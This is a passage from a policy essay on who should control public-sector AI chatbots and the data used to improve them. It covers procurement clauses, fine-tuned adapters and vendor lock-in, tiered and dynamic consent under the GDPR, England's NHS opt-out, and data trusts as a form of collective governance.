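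The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, revised in March 2025, are a voluntary template for public buyers. They reserve a public body's datasets for that body and let the supplier use them only for the contract, unless an annex allows more. They also provide for the supplier to hand over datasets on request. But they leave intellectual property in the AI system itself to the rest of the contract, so a city using the template would still have to settle who owns a fine-tuned model. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses that agencies can adapt to each purchase.

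The main difference between GSA's clause and these templates is that GSA's is mandatory for the contracts it covers. A supplier can talk an inexperienced buyer out of an optional clause, but an official who has to include the clause can refuse to discuss dropping it.

### The city at the end of its contract

Suppose the city bought its benefits chatbot on the terms of GSA's March draft and gave the vendor written permission to fine-tune it. American cities can buy information technology through some GSA contracts, so the city might not have had to copy the clause. The vendor trained an adapter on a few thousand answers that caseworkers had corrected. After three years the contract ends, and the city chooses another supplier.

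The city owns the adapter, which holds only the changes to the base model. A language model contains many large grids of numbers. One grid might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter could store its change to that grid as two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. Multiplying these grids produces a full-sized grid of changes, which the system adds to the original grid.

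Training fitted those changes to one particular set of base weights. The grids may not fit a model of a different size. In a different model of the same size, they would change numbers that serve other purposes, and the answers would probably get worse. The city therefore cannot use the file it owns without the original base model, and its licence for that model has just expired. GSA's March draft called the licence "irrevocable" but granted it only for the duration of the contract.

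Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, would not help. It would produce a complete model, but most of that model's abilities would still come from the developer's base model, which the contractor's side keeps. Under the June draft, contractors did not have to disclose model weights, so a vendor could argue that it need not hand over a file that would let the city run the developer's product.

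The city's other assets are easier to move.

| What the city built up | Does the city keep it? | Can a new supplier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility pages and other documents | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Yes, because it counts as government data | Yes, though the new model may respond to it differently |
| Questions, answers and caseworkers' corrections | Yes, if the city exports them before deletion | Yes, as training examples |
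| Search index | Only if the city asks for it before deletion | Perhaps, but the supplier can rebuild it from the documents |
| Adapter | Only if the city asks for it before deletion | Only with the same base model |

The corrections are worth more to the city than the adapter, because a new supplier could use a few thousand good examples to train another adapter on another base model. The training would probably cost less than checking the result. Some of the examples would be out of date. An answer from before September, when the council opened the rent supplement to working students, would train the new model on the old rule. The city should therefore ask for the export to include the date of each correction and the version of the rule it was based on.

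The city would have to plan for its exit when it bought the service if it wanted to keep the improved model itself. It could require an open base model, which another host can run under the model's public licence. Or it could negotiate a licence to the base model that lasts beyond the contract, and obtain either the weights or a promise from the host to keep the model running. A year of continued hosting would give the city time to test a replacement. A promise from the product vendor alone would not be enough if another company hosts the model and can retire it.

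An open base model would be the simplest choice for many cities, but federal buyers may find one harder to use. GSA's issued clause still contains requirements on foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass these on to suppliers of fully open models, which publish their training code and data as well as their weights, but this exception does not cover models that publish only their weights. An agency would therefore have to consider the requirements before building a service on a model like Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model behind Cursor's Composer.

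### Who can insist on these terms

GSA made concessions even though the federal government, as one of the largest buyers in the world, had unusual bargaining power. Between March and June, GSA narrowed the government's licence, and in the issued clause it softened the duty to vet AI subcontractors from due diligence to best efforts. Some of these changes corrected terms that had been too broad, but they also show that the government could not simply dictate its terms.

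Prices are further evidence of the government's bargaining position. GSA negotiates discounts for federal agencies through its OneGov programme. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports that OpenAI had supplied ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Anthropic had supplied Claude for $1 per user. Both deals were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI replaced its deal with discounted usage-based prices that run until the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its $1 offer to October 31.

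GSA says OneGov's AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees have saved $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 per employee. Agencies benefited from the low prices, but by the time they end, staff know the product, and the agency may have written prompts and connected its documents to suit it.

Suppose an agency would have to spend $500,000 to retrain its staff and test a rival product. Switching would save money only if the rival were more than $500,000 cheaper over the life of the new contract, so the current vendor could raise its prices by nearly that much without losing the customer. Export rights and time to test a successor help reduce this cost. OpenAI's new prices show that a buyer can learn little from a $1 price about what the service will cost once people depend on it. They are not evidence that OpenAI exploited the cost of switching, because they are still discounted and agencies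 had other offers to compare.

A city has much less bargaining power than GSA. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement described the major developers' terms as non-negotiable even for federal contractors, and a council with one procurement officer is unlikely to do better. British councils also lack clear and consistent guidance on how to buy AI in the public interest, according to *Buying AI* (2024), a review of the existing guidance by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London.

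Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause "without assuming GSA's bargaining power", and the same advice suits a city. The city could concentrate on a few terms that cost a vendor little, such as a ban on training without permission and an export of the city's corrections. Both fit the default terms that large vendors already offer business customers. Cities may be able to get the expensive terms, such as a licence to the base model after the contract ends, only if they buy together.

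### The residents' place in the contract

Even if the city won every one of these terms, its residents would still have no direct say. Under GSA's March draft, a question a resident typed into a government chatbot became government data, and the government held "full ownership" of it, including any personal information. A contracting officer could authorise other uses in writing, and the draft did not require anyone to ask the resident.

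A council and its residents can want different things. A council short of money might let the vendor train its shared model on the chatbot's logs in return for a lower price. The saving would benefit taxpayers in general, while the risk to privacy would fall on the people who had asked about debt, illness or a violent partner. Elections are a weak check on such a decision, because few people base their vote on a clause in a software contract.

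Residents might not learn enough to object. The March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless a specific law required it. Contractors have legitimate secrets to protect, but that documentation could include the model's known biases and limitations. The council's claim to control rests on its accountability to residents. It can strengthen that claim by publishing the terms on training and any permission it later gives to use residents' data for other purposes.

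## The case for control by each person, through tiered consent

A resident who asks the city's chatbot for advice about rent has not agreed to help a company improve its product, just as a patient who lets a doctor examine her has not joined a clinical trial. She may have had no other way to get help. If the council can trade her words for a discount, the purpose for which she gave them no longer limits how they are used. Tiered consent would require her separate permission before each further use.

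Medical researchers have argued about consent for decades. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) base the duty to ask for it on respect for persons, which they take to mean giving people as much control over their personal information "as is reasonably achievable", a standard that leaves room to argue about cost.

NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) describes 18 hours of workshops on when patients should be able to opt out of data sharing. Most participants wanted the answer to depend on how the data is used, a preference that a single yes or no can't express. Some 77% would give up the opt-out where the NHS uses records to plan and improve its own services, but participants wanted to keep it for research, partly because they worried about companies profiting. The opposing view is that people who use a free public service owe it something in return. By the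 end, about a quarter of the 106 remaining participants saw a strong argument on these grounds for allowing no opt-out at all.

### A ladder of permissions

Tiered consent can be pictured as a ladder, on which each rung takes a resident's words further from the question she asked.

| Permission | What it allows in the invented city | Records it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Run the service | The chatbot answers her question, and a caseworker can look up the exchange if she appeals | The exchange, its date and the date for deleting it |
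| Check and correct the service locally | City staff read the exchange and use it to rewrite a page, change the prompt or train the city's own copy | The same, plus who read it and which repair or model version used it |
| Improve a model kept by public bodies | Several cities train a shared model on it | The same, plus her permission, attached to the exchange, and a list of every body with a copy |
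| Improve the vendor's commercial model | The vendor trains the model it sells to everyone | The same records at the vendor, plus the wording she agreed to and a way to pass on a change of mind before the next training run |

England already runs a much simpler version for health records. Its national data opt-out lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. According to NHS England's *National data opt out*, a central list holds each refusal under the patient's NHS number. The refusal stays there until the patient changes it, and remains after the patient dies. The UK Health Security Agency checks people against that list through a secure messaging service, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*. When NHS Digital applied opt-outs to data it was releasing, it removed the full record of each patient who had opted out and told the recipient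 how many patients it had left out.

That system stores one answer per person, but tiered consent needs an answer for each tier, and the answers have to follow the data to other organisations. Kaye and colleagues propose "sticky policies", machine-readable rules that travel with the data in an encrypted package. A vendor's training software would read the rule attached to an exchange and skip the exchange if the resident had refused. But a company allowed to open an exchange to investigate an attack could still copy the text for training, so the contract would have to forbid that and the city would have to check that the company complied.

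Many of the city's residents also use a council chatbot without logging in, which creates a problem the NHS largely avoids. To let them withdraw consent later, the council would need to know which conversations were theirs, so a system designed to protect privacy could end anonymous use. The council could instead give each conversation a reference number and attach the permission to that. Residents who kept the number could withdraw later, though most would probably lose it.

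Taiwan has shown that individual choice over health data can work on a national scale. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) describes the Health Passbook, an app in which people choose which outside providers may receive their health information. The government verifies the providers first, so users don't have to investigate each one. The providers use the data to offer personal health services, a purpose that is easier to explain to a user than improving a general model.

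### Broad and dynamic consent

Tiered consent developed in biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for research. A biobank cannot describe every future study when a donor signs up, so many ask for broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a wide range of research governed by set rules. A vendor that asks for permission "to improve our services" makes a similar request, usually with fewer limits on what it may do.

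Dynamic consent gives donors an online account where they can see how researchers use their data and change their permissions. *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) traces the idea to a 2008 project meant to make switching consent on and off as easy as turning a tap. Donors can also withdraw from one kind of study while staying in the others, which Kaye and colleagues expect will keep some people who would otherwise leave altogether.

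Critics predicted that donors would tire of constant requests and stop reading them. Kaye and colleagues reply that a donor can still choose broad consent and ask for no updates. Experience mostly supports them. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,393 adults in a health study in northern Italy. More than 98% agreed to each form of data sharing, and only 22 people changed any of their choices between 2011 and 2018. In RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, most participants also never updated their choices. Teare and colleagues accept that this could mean people were content or that they could not be bothered.

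The CHRIS participants were volunteers in a local study who filled in the form at a study centre, after watching a film and with an assistant available to answer questions. Someone applying for emergency housing on a phone has neither the time nor the help. She may also face similar forms from the hospital and from her children's school, where it is harder to say who should decide. Teare and colleagues compare these repeated requests to cookie notices, which overwhelm people because every website has its own, and suggest letting people manage all their health data choices in one place. Participants in the NHS England workshops wanted the same thing, with the option of a single choice for people who did not care about the details.

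### What people choose

In *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) studied real choices by 18,212 people in an Australian genetic screening project. Everyone could answer ten optional questions about future uses of their data, but only 23.5% did. The rest gave broad consent on another page. Of those who answered, 78% allowed universities to use their data, 59% allowed governments and 34% allowed companies.

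Most people who skipped the questions had never seen them. Nearly all participants enrolled through a website that put the questions on a separate page, which they had to open from a menu. Of those who made no choices there, 91% never opened the page. Another 86 people enrolled by a different route, usually because of a technical problem, and saw the questions while signing up. Answering was still optional, but 87% did. This group was small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

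How a system treats people who don't answer therefore matters more than how it words the questions. Only 1,444 participants, or 8% of the whole group, expressly allowed commercial use. If broad consent also covered companies, adding everyone who skipped the questions would raise the figure to 84%. A vendor could cite the higher figure as evidence of public support, and a privacy campaigner could cite the lower one.

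People may also care more about knowing how their data is used than about controlling it. *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions* asked 2,601 people whether they would join a national study of genes and environment, and randomly varied the consent model. Under broad consent, 64% said they would share their data, compared with 75% when they could choose from a menu of uses and 73% under dynamic consent. The differences almost disappeared when the description also promised a website showing which studies used their information and what each had learned. The question was hypothetical, so actual choices might differ. A city could offer such a page cheaply, whatever else it decided.

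Some people are happy to let others decide. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of earlier studies, cites one in which 86% of participants accepted research ethics committees deciding how to use their blood. In another, 60% of 279 participants wanted some limit on their consent. Asking everyone to make detailed choices would suit only some people.

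### Consent to a public authority

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence doesn't count as consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, warn against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where a public authority decides how the data is used. Someone who needs housing benefit may reasonably fear that refusing a request from the office that pays it will harm her claim.

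Public bodies can still obtain valid consent in some cases. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent give the example of a municipality that offers residents email updates about roadworks. Residents who decline lose no essential service and can find the same information on the municipality's website, so the consent of those who sign up can be valid.

By the same reasoning, consent is least suitable for the bottom rung of the ladder, where a resident has to provide her details to get help. It works better for the vendor's commercial model, because she can refuse and still get her answer. The city would have to make sure that the chatbot worked equally well for people who refused, and that caseworkers could not see who had refused.

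For the lower rungs, public bodies usually rely on other legal grounds. The most common is that using the data is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority, with a basis in law. Another is a legal obligation. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" for their official tasks, although a vendor that trains its own product as a controller may try to. Health data needs a further justification, such as providing care, research under suitable safeguards or the person's explicit consent. A council can fairly argue that correcting its own chatbot is necessary for advising residents, but it would find it much harder to argue the same about improving a company's worldwide product.

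The legal ground determines what the resident can do later. If the council relied on consent, she can withdraw it without giving a reason and the council must stop, though its earlier use remains lawful. If it relied on a public task, she has no consent to withdraw. She can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the council must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers. If the law obliges the council to use the data, she has no right to object under this rule. (Neither withdrawing nor objecting removes what a model has already learned.)

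By the end of September 2026, more than 44,000 people had used the British version of the right to object in a campaign against the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which runs on Palantir's software. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform* that they wanted the NHS to stop using their records on the platform, and to pause while it considered their requests. NHS England said it would respond under data protection law.

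The national data opt-out would not have achieved this for them. It is a health service policy, separate from GDPR consent and from the right to object. In April, Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *NHS*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that the opt-out did not currently apply to the platform. A patient who had opted out nationally could therefore still have needed to file an objection. A city that offered its residents tiered permissions would likewise have to explain which choices were legal rights and which were promises it could later change.

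In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would confirm that a company can have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests outweigh the company's. People would get an unconditional right to object and would no longer have to explain their situation. This would favour an opt-out over asking first for the vendor's commercial model. It would make little difference to a council's official tasks, because the council cannot rely on legitimate interests for those.

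### England's opt-out figures

*Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter to MPs, dated August 21, 2026, from James Frith, the minister for health innovation. Frith wrote that a 2021 scheme to collect data from family doctors' records had pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5%. About 20,000 more people opted out in 2023, when the NHS announced the Federated Data Platform, and about 60,000 more did so over four months in 2026, which is only about 0.1% of England's population.

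Frith's starting figure looks too low. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026), a briefing from a campaign group for medical privacy, cites official statistics showing an opt-out rate of 2.2% in 2016 and 1,602,910 opt-outs in July 2018, nearly 3% of the population. Kelly, in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, reports about 107,000 more in May 2021 and nearly 1.3 million in June. The 2018 count and Kelly's figures add up to about three million, the total that the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) gives for the period after the scheme's launch. The rate therefore probably doubled in 2021, rather than rising more than fivefold.

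Opt-outs surged when a new scheme got into the news, and the rate has changed little since 2021. The steady rate may not mean that most patients are content, because many do not know what choice they have made. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 adults in May 2026, in which 27% thought they had opted out and another 36% did not know they could opt out. The actual opt-out rate was 5.62%. The survey covered the whole UK and the opt-out covers only England, but that cannot explain most of the gap. Many people seem to believe they have a protection they don't have. The NHS England workshops recommended reminding everyone of their status from time to time, which would correct this mistake and probably raise the opt-out rate.

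### Who disappears from the training data

The model learns less from groups that opt out of training more often. Suppose 5% of a region's 1,000,000 residents opt out, but 20% do in one group of 50,000, perhaps people who have left a violent partner.

Group's share before: 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5%

Group's share after: 40,000 / 950,000 ≈ 4.2%

The group loses about a sixth of its share. The region can correct for this by giving each of the group's remaining examples about 1.19 times its normal weight in training. But the correction works only if the people who stayed ask questions similar to the ones asked by people who left. If nearly everyone with a secret address opted out, extra weight on the others would not teach the model how to advise such a person.

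The bias could be much greater if the region had to ask for permission first. Suppose 30% of all residents agreed but only 10% of this group did. The group would then make up 5,000 of the 300,000 people who supplied data, or about 1.7%. Consent under the GDPR always has to be requested first, since silence does not count as agreement. This gives each person the strongest protection, but it may also produce the least representative model.

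Such differences are likely. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* describes an American survey of 13,000 people in which about two-thirds were willing to take part in research under any consent model. People who were Black, had less education or a lower income, or distrusted health care were more reluctant. In the NHS England interviews, transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse were especially worried about misuse of their data. Some of these people depend heavily on public services, so a benefits chatbot would need to serve them well.

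It is less clear how much harm the English opt-outs have done. The University of Cambridge page warns of a significant risk of bias that could lead to wrong decisions on health policy. medConfidential replies that opt-out rates are broadly the same in rich and poor areas, and that researchers who predict damage rarely publish evidence of it. That challenge is fair for large studies of common illnesses. But rates could still differ among small groups within those areas, and a model has the fewest examples of people in these groups even before anyone opts out.

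A public body can ask permission and still serve these groups. It can write test questions with organisations that represent them, pay volunteers to try the chatbot, and correct its documents where the answers are wrong. This costs more than using the logs, but nobody has to give up a private conversation.

### Other people's data, and the model itself

A resident who asks a city's chatbot whether she can claim support after leaving her husband may mention his name, his job and their son's illness. She can consent to the use of her own information, but her husband never used the chatbot and nobody has asked for his consent. Biobanks have a similar problem because one person's genes reveal something about their relatives. Teare and colleagues note that researchers have explored dynamic consent for decisions by groups, including Indigenous communities. Group consent suits a community that already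 has a way to decide together, but the people named in a city's chat logs have little in common beyond being mentioned there.

The city could remove names and other details before training, and it should do so whatever the resident chose. But an unusual job, a small town and a rare illness may together still identify the husband. Individual consent doesn't solve this problem well, so somebody else has to decide which conversations are too revealing to use.

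The ladder also gives residents no direct say over the improved model. A resident can withhold her conversation, but she cannot decide when the chatbot should refer people to a caseworker or what the vendor may charge another city for the improvement. Her refusal will barely change a model trained on a million other conversations, and she will still have to use that model.

Refusals can still have a large effect when many people refuse together. After more than a million people opted out in 2021, the NHS paused its plan to collect family doctors' data. In 2026, Frith warned that the government might not be able to deliver the benefits of its ten-year health plan if patients stopped sharing their data. But patients could only threaten to withhold their records, which is a crude way to negotiate how a model should behave. They also relied on campaigners to find out about the plans and organise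 the response. 38 Degrees, the group behind the 44,000 objections, had no formal duty to the patients.

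## The case for control by trustees: data trusts

A boycott by residents might push a vendor to improve its terms, but residents have little time to organise one, read the contract and check whether the vendor keeps its promises. A trustee could do this work for all of them. Unlike a campaign group, a trustee would have a legal duty to put the residents first, which a court could enforce.

Delacroix and Lawrence set out the most detailed design for a data trust in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They call the present system feudal because companies gather data from millions of people, and each person deals with them alone. Their precedent is the freehold land societies of almost two centuries ago, which helped people of modest means acquire enough land to qualify for a vote.

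### Rights instead of property

In a trust, one person holds something of value and must manage it for somebody else's benefit. Data does not fit this arrangement well, because anyone can copy it and English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. Lawyers advising the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, therefore concluded that data could not form the basis of a legal trust.

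Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees would hold people's rights over the data. Trustees already routinely hold bank accounts, which are only rights to receive payment from the bank. The GDPR gives people rights to see their data, move it to another service and, in some cases, have it erased. Members would pool these rights and trustees would exercise them under written terms, while the data could stay where it was.

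European law does not yet fully allow this. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints and court cases for them, but the regulation makes no similar provision for exercising their rights of access, portability and erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence think national laws could fill the gap without breaching EU law.

The right to move data applies only where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, and councils mostly rely on their public tasks. The right to erasure also has an exception for such tasks. Trustees could demand copies of residents' conversations and object to particular uses, but they could not simply remove them from the council's control. They would have more leverage over a vendor that trained its own product as a data controller.

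### Undivided loyalty

A trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty in negligence law to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. She may charge for her work, but she can't otherwise profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with those of its members. If members bring a claim, the trustee has to show that she acted prudently, openly, impartially and with undivided loyalty.

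This rules out the vendor as trustee. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed making companies that collect data "information fiduciaries", with duties narrow enough for them to keep profiting from the data. Delacroix and Lawrence compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. A council has a milder conflict of interest, since it may want to trade its residents' data for a lower price from the vendor.

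A trustee could also help when a resident tells the chatbot about other people, for example by describing her husband's job and their son's illness. Individual consent handles such cases badly. Delacroix and Lawrence would require trustees to check that the data is the member's to give. For genetic data, they suggest a trust in which a person places her genome for the benefit of her children or other relatives. A trust for chatbot logs could also protect people who aren't members, by holding back conversations that expose them.

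### Choosing and leaving a trust

Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. One might release health data readily for research, another might seek the best price and a third might take as few risks as possible. People could choose a trust while they were well, instead of facing a consent form while waiting for a diagnosis. They could switch if they changed their minds. For this to work, new trusts would have to be easy to set up, and members' data would have to be secure, portable and erasable.

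Leaving a data trust is harder when the data concerns several people, such as recordings from a device that a whole household uses. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust write its own rules for separating such data. With a language model, leaving stops only future training on the member's conversations.

Letting residents choose among trusts also weakens the trustees' bargaining position. If residents were spread evenly over ten trusts, a vendor that disliked the strictest trust's terms could reject them and lose only 10% of the data. A single trust could withhold all of it, but residents who disagreed with its policy would have no other trust to join. Delacroix and Lawrence expect popular trusts to gain influence as they grow, which would help with bargaining but leave dissenters with fewer serious alternatives.

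### Cooperatives, contracts and intermediaries

Organisations use the name "data trust" loosely. The ODI writes that its data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow the idea of trustees with binding responsibilities. The Tony Blair Institute has proposed a "National Data Trust" for health records that the government and the NHS would control, with investment from industry. These differences determine whom the decision-makers have to serve.

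| Arrangement | Who decides how others may use the data | What they owe the people concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Legal data trust | Trustees, under the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually through votes and elected directors | Whatever the cooperative's rules and company law require |
| Contractual pool | The organisations that signed the contract | Whatever the contract promises, though people outside it often can't enforce it |
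| EU data intermediary | The people or companies that share data through it | Neutrality, including a ban on using the data for its own ends |
| EU data altruism organisation | The organisation, within the permissions people gave | Non-profit use for purposes in the general interest |

Driver's Seat, for example, is a driver-owned cooperative that analyses drivers' data to help them work more profitably. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) describes it as one of several ways to give people collective control without a trust. A trust can closely resemble a cooperative if its terms require the trustees to consult members continually.

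The two EU arrangements come from the Data Governance Act of 2022. An intermediary mainly connects those who have data with those who want it. It must act in people's best interests when it helps them exercise their data rights, but it has no general mandate to bargain for a community.

### From the data to the model

Data rights give trustees no direct power over a trained model, so trustees would have to get it by contract, in exchange for releasing data. In the invented city, the trustees might offer the vendor 20,000 corrected conversations for one year, as follows.

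| Step | What the trustees do | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Release the data for a fixed period | Let the vendor train an adapter on the conversations for 12 months | The council's, because it holds the logs, and the vendor's, to keep this training in a separate adapter |
| Attach conditions | Require the chatbot to send doubtful cases to a caseworker, and let other councils use the adapter but not debt collectors | The vendor's, for both conditions, and the base model developer's for anything that depends on the base model |
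| Audit each new version | Run several hundred unpublished test questions before release and compare the answers with the approved version's | The vendor's, for early access and the power to delay a release |
| Refuse renewal | Stop supplying conversations and have the vendor withdraw the adapter | Nobody's to stop offering data that needs their permission; the vendor's, in advance, to withdraw the adapter |

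The trustees should fight hardest for the separate adapter. If the vendor trained its shared model on the conversations, refusing renewal would only keep new conversations out of the next version. With an adapter, the vendor can switch off the improvement on the day the permission ends. It can also show the trustees how large the improvement is by running the same test questions with the adapter on and off.

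The vendor might reject all these terms and train on somebody else's data. The trustees' leverage depends on how much the vendor needs their data, and Cursor's small gains from its users' reactions suggest that some vendors could do without it. Trustees would have more leverage if they held rare data, such as thousands of expert corrections in a minority language.

Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on the removal of posts, is a partial precedent for using a trust to govern a company's decisions. Jack Hardinges of the ODI noted in a 2020 review that Facebook set up the board using a purpose trust under Delaware law. But Facebook also wrote the board's remit. Trustees of a public service's data would need to negotiate their own remit before handing over any data.

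### Trials, registrations and one survivor

The British government paid for the first serious trials. From December 2018 to March 2019, the ODI examined whether data trusts could help fight the illegal wildlife trade, reduce food waste and improve services in the London borough of Greenwich. The Greenwich study looked at parking, electric car charging and heating in social housing. The ODI found plenty of interest in trusts, and thought they could help where parties had conflicting interests, such as academics who collect wildlife images and developers who want to build products with them.

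None of the three studies had set up a working trust when it ended. The wildlife group was still looking for money to set one up, and the ODI called for funding for a further phase. Four months was long enough to ask people what they wanted, but much too short to find out whether trustees could refuse a powerful partner.

In 2018, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a civic data trust for information that sensors would collect in a new waterfront district in Toronto. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser that October because the trust would not have required other companies to remove identifying details when they collected the data. Critics also objected that a company was designing the body meant to oversee it. Because the trust lacked legitimacy, Sidewalk Labs agreed in October 2019 to drop it and leave data governance to existing law and Waterfront Toronto,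 the public agency in charge of the site. The company abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, tried to start from communities instead. In 2022 it backed a trust for Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and another for a study of children born in Scotland (Gardner, 2022). A third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, was based on the hope that patients would share more of their records if someone explained the uses and asked for permission differently, according to the University of Cambridge. These pilots dealt with access to data, so even if they succeeded, they would not show that trustees can control a trained model.

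Practitioners were also struggling to put the full design into practice. In 2021, Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people working on data trusts and related projects. The features that the researchers expected of a trust included pooled data or rights, collective negotiation and independent trustees with fiduciary duties. Respondents were optimistic, but existing projects had only some of the expected features.

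The EU tried to regulate data intermediaries through the Data Governance Act, which required them to notify the authorities and keep the service in a separate legal entity. *Data Intermediation Services*, a page by the web analytics company SealMetrics, reports that only 27 registered, compared with the 100 to 150 that officials had expected, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of the rules. That may be part of the explanation, but weak demand would produce the same figure. The count also includes services for sharing business data, so it is a poor measure of how many people have someone to bargain for them.

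The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would make registration voluntary and move the rules into the Data Act. Only registered intermediaries could use an official EU label, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. EU governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is not expected to settle its own until February 2027, so the present rules still apply.

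KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the governments' text also keeps the Commission's plan to let companies rely on legitimate interests for AI training. Trustees could then do little by withholding consent. They would have to organise objections instead, and their power would depend on how easily a company could override an objection.

UK Biobank, a charitable company that has looked after samples and genetic data from about half a million people since 2006, is the most successful institution similar to a data trust. Its directors are also charity trustees. It had advantages that most of the pilots lacked, including long-term funding from the Medical Research Council and the medical charity Wellcome, a single purpose that participants understood when they joined, and a collection that researchers could not easily get elsewhere. But its trustees must further its charitable purpose,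 health research, and do not act as each participant's agent. A trust that had to bargain for residents against a council or vendor would have a more contentious job and probably fewer willing funders.

### Who pays

A trust that could audit language models would need a lawyer, a technical specialist, some administrative staff and insurance. If these cost $600,000 a year, the cost per member would be $3 in a trust with 200,000 members but $120 in one with 5,000, so small towns would have to share a trust.

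Hardinges suggests that the organisations that contribute data may be willing to pay if the trust serves their own aims, and that some trusts could charge for access. But trustees who depend on access fees have a reason to approve more access, and those who depend on a council's annual grant may hesitate to oppose the council. A fixed levy on every public AI contract, due whether or not the trustees release any data, would make them more independent.

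Insurance matters because a strict duty does little for members if the trustee can't afford to compensate them. Delacroix and Lawrence raise but don't answer the questions of who should pay for it and whether trustees serve the public in much the same way as doctors and so deserve public funding.

### Who appoints the trustees

If people had to sign up for a trust themselves, those who already understood data would be the most likely to join. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore consider publicly funded default trusts, which would enrol everyone who made no choice, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension. They warn that this is paternalistic and would need easy exits, frequent reminders and regular reviews. It would also need a legal basis other than consent.

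A default trust makes the choice of trustees more important, since most members would not have picked them. Trustees appointed by the council might be reluctant to embarrass it, while elections could attract few voters and favour organised groups. Even honest trustees could come to depend on the vendor to explain how its model works. Hardinges observes that organisations holding data tend to dominate their partnerships with foundations and universities.

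Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that communities should have formal authority themselves. They call this a "Right to AI" and support it partly because the public produces the data and lives with the decisions. They adapt planning expert Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. On their bottom tier, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. On the next, a company takes some of their feedback into account. Government control comes third, because officials can enforce standards but may overlook what local people know. Citizens hold the most power on the top tier, through data trusts, cooperative ownership of training data, and assemblies that oversee deployment and audits.

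By that measure, a trust run entirely by professionals would fall short even if they were loyal, because they might never ask members what the chatbot should do. Mushkani and colleagues would still give specialists a large role in fields such as health care, where the community could set the aims and experts could work out the technical details.

Mushkani and colleagues reviewed nine participatory projects, which had mixed results. In one, donors, volunteers, charities and staff designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In a test on past data, it sent more donations than human staff had to poorer places with less access to food. But many of the projects shared knowledge more than power, and outsiders turned some volunteers' work on African-language translation into commercial products. Critics of local control fear that citizens' bodies will lack expertise or entrench local prejudices.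 Mushkani and colleagues answer that central regulation can set common standards and mediation can limit bias, but they leave the question of who pays to future research.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) tried to put residents' values into a model. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped produce 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, which Mushkani used to fine-tune an image generator. In a later workshop, residents preferred the new version in 700 judgments and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100. Mushkani treats this neutrality as a reason for more discussion, and warns against training it away. Trustees who asked their members how a benefits chatbot should behave might also find that most had no settled view. The trustees would then have to use their own judgment.

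### A council's statutory powers

A trust can't take over duties that the law gives to a public body. The council must decide benefit claims, correct wrong advice and keep records for appeals, even if trustees would prefer it to delete a conversation. English law also stops a public authority from contracting out of its statutory duties. Delacroix and Lawrence accept such limits, and suggest that lawmakers might require every trust to share some health data for the public good.

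But a council can agree to limits on things the law doesn't require it to do. No statute obliges it to help a vendor improve a commercial product, so it could promise not to license its chatbot logs for that purpose without the trustees' approval. The promise would last only as long as the agreement, which a later council could decline to renew.

Legislation would be more durable. Hardinges points to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent body that British law gives a role in decisions about confidential patient information. But the group only advises, and a public authority makes the final decision. Trustees who wanted a permanent veto over commercial training would need a law that gave them more than an advisory role.

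## The case for control by the public at large: public-interest licences and public models

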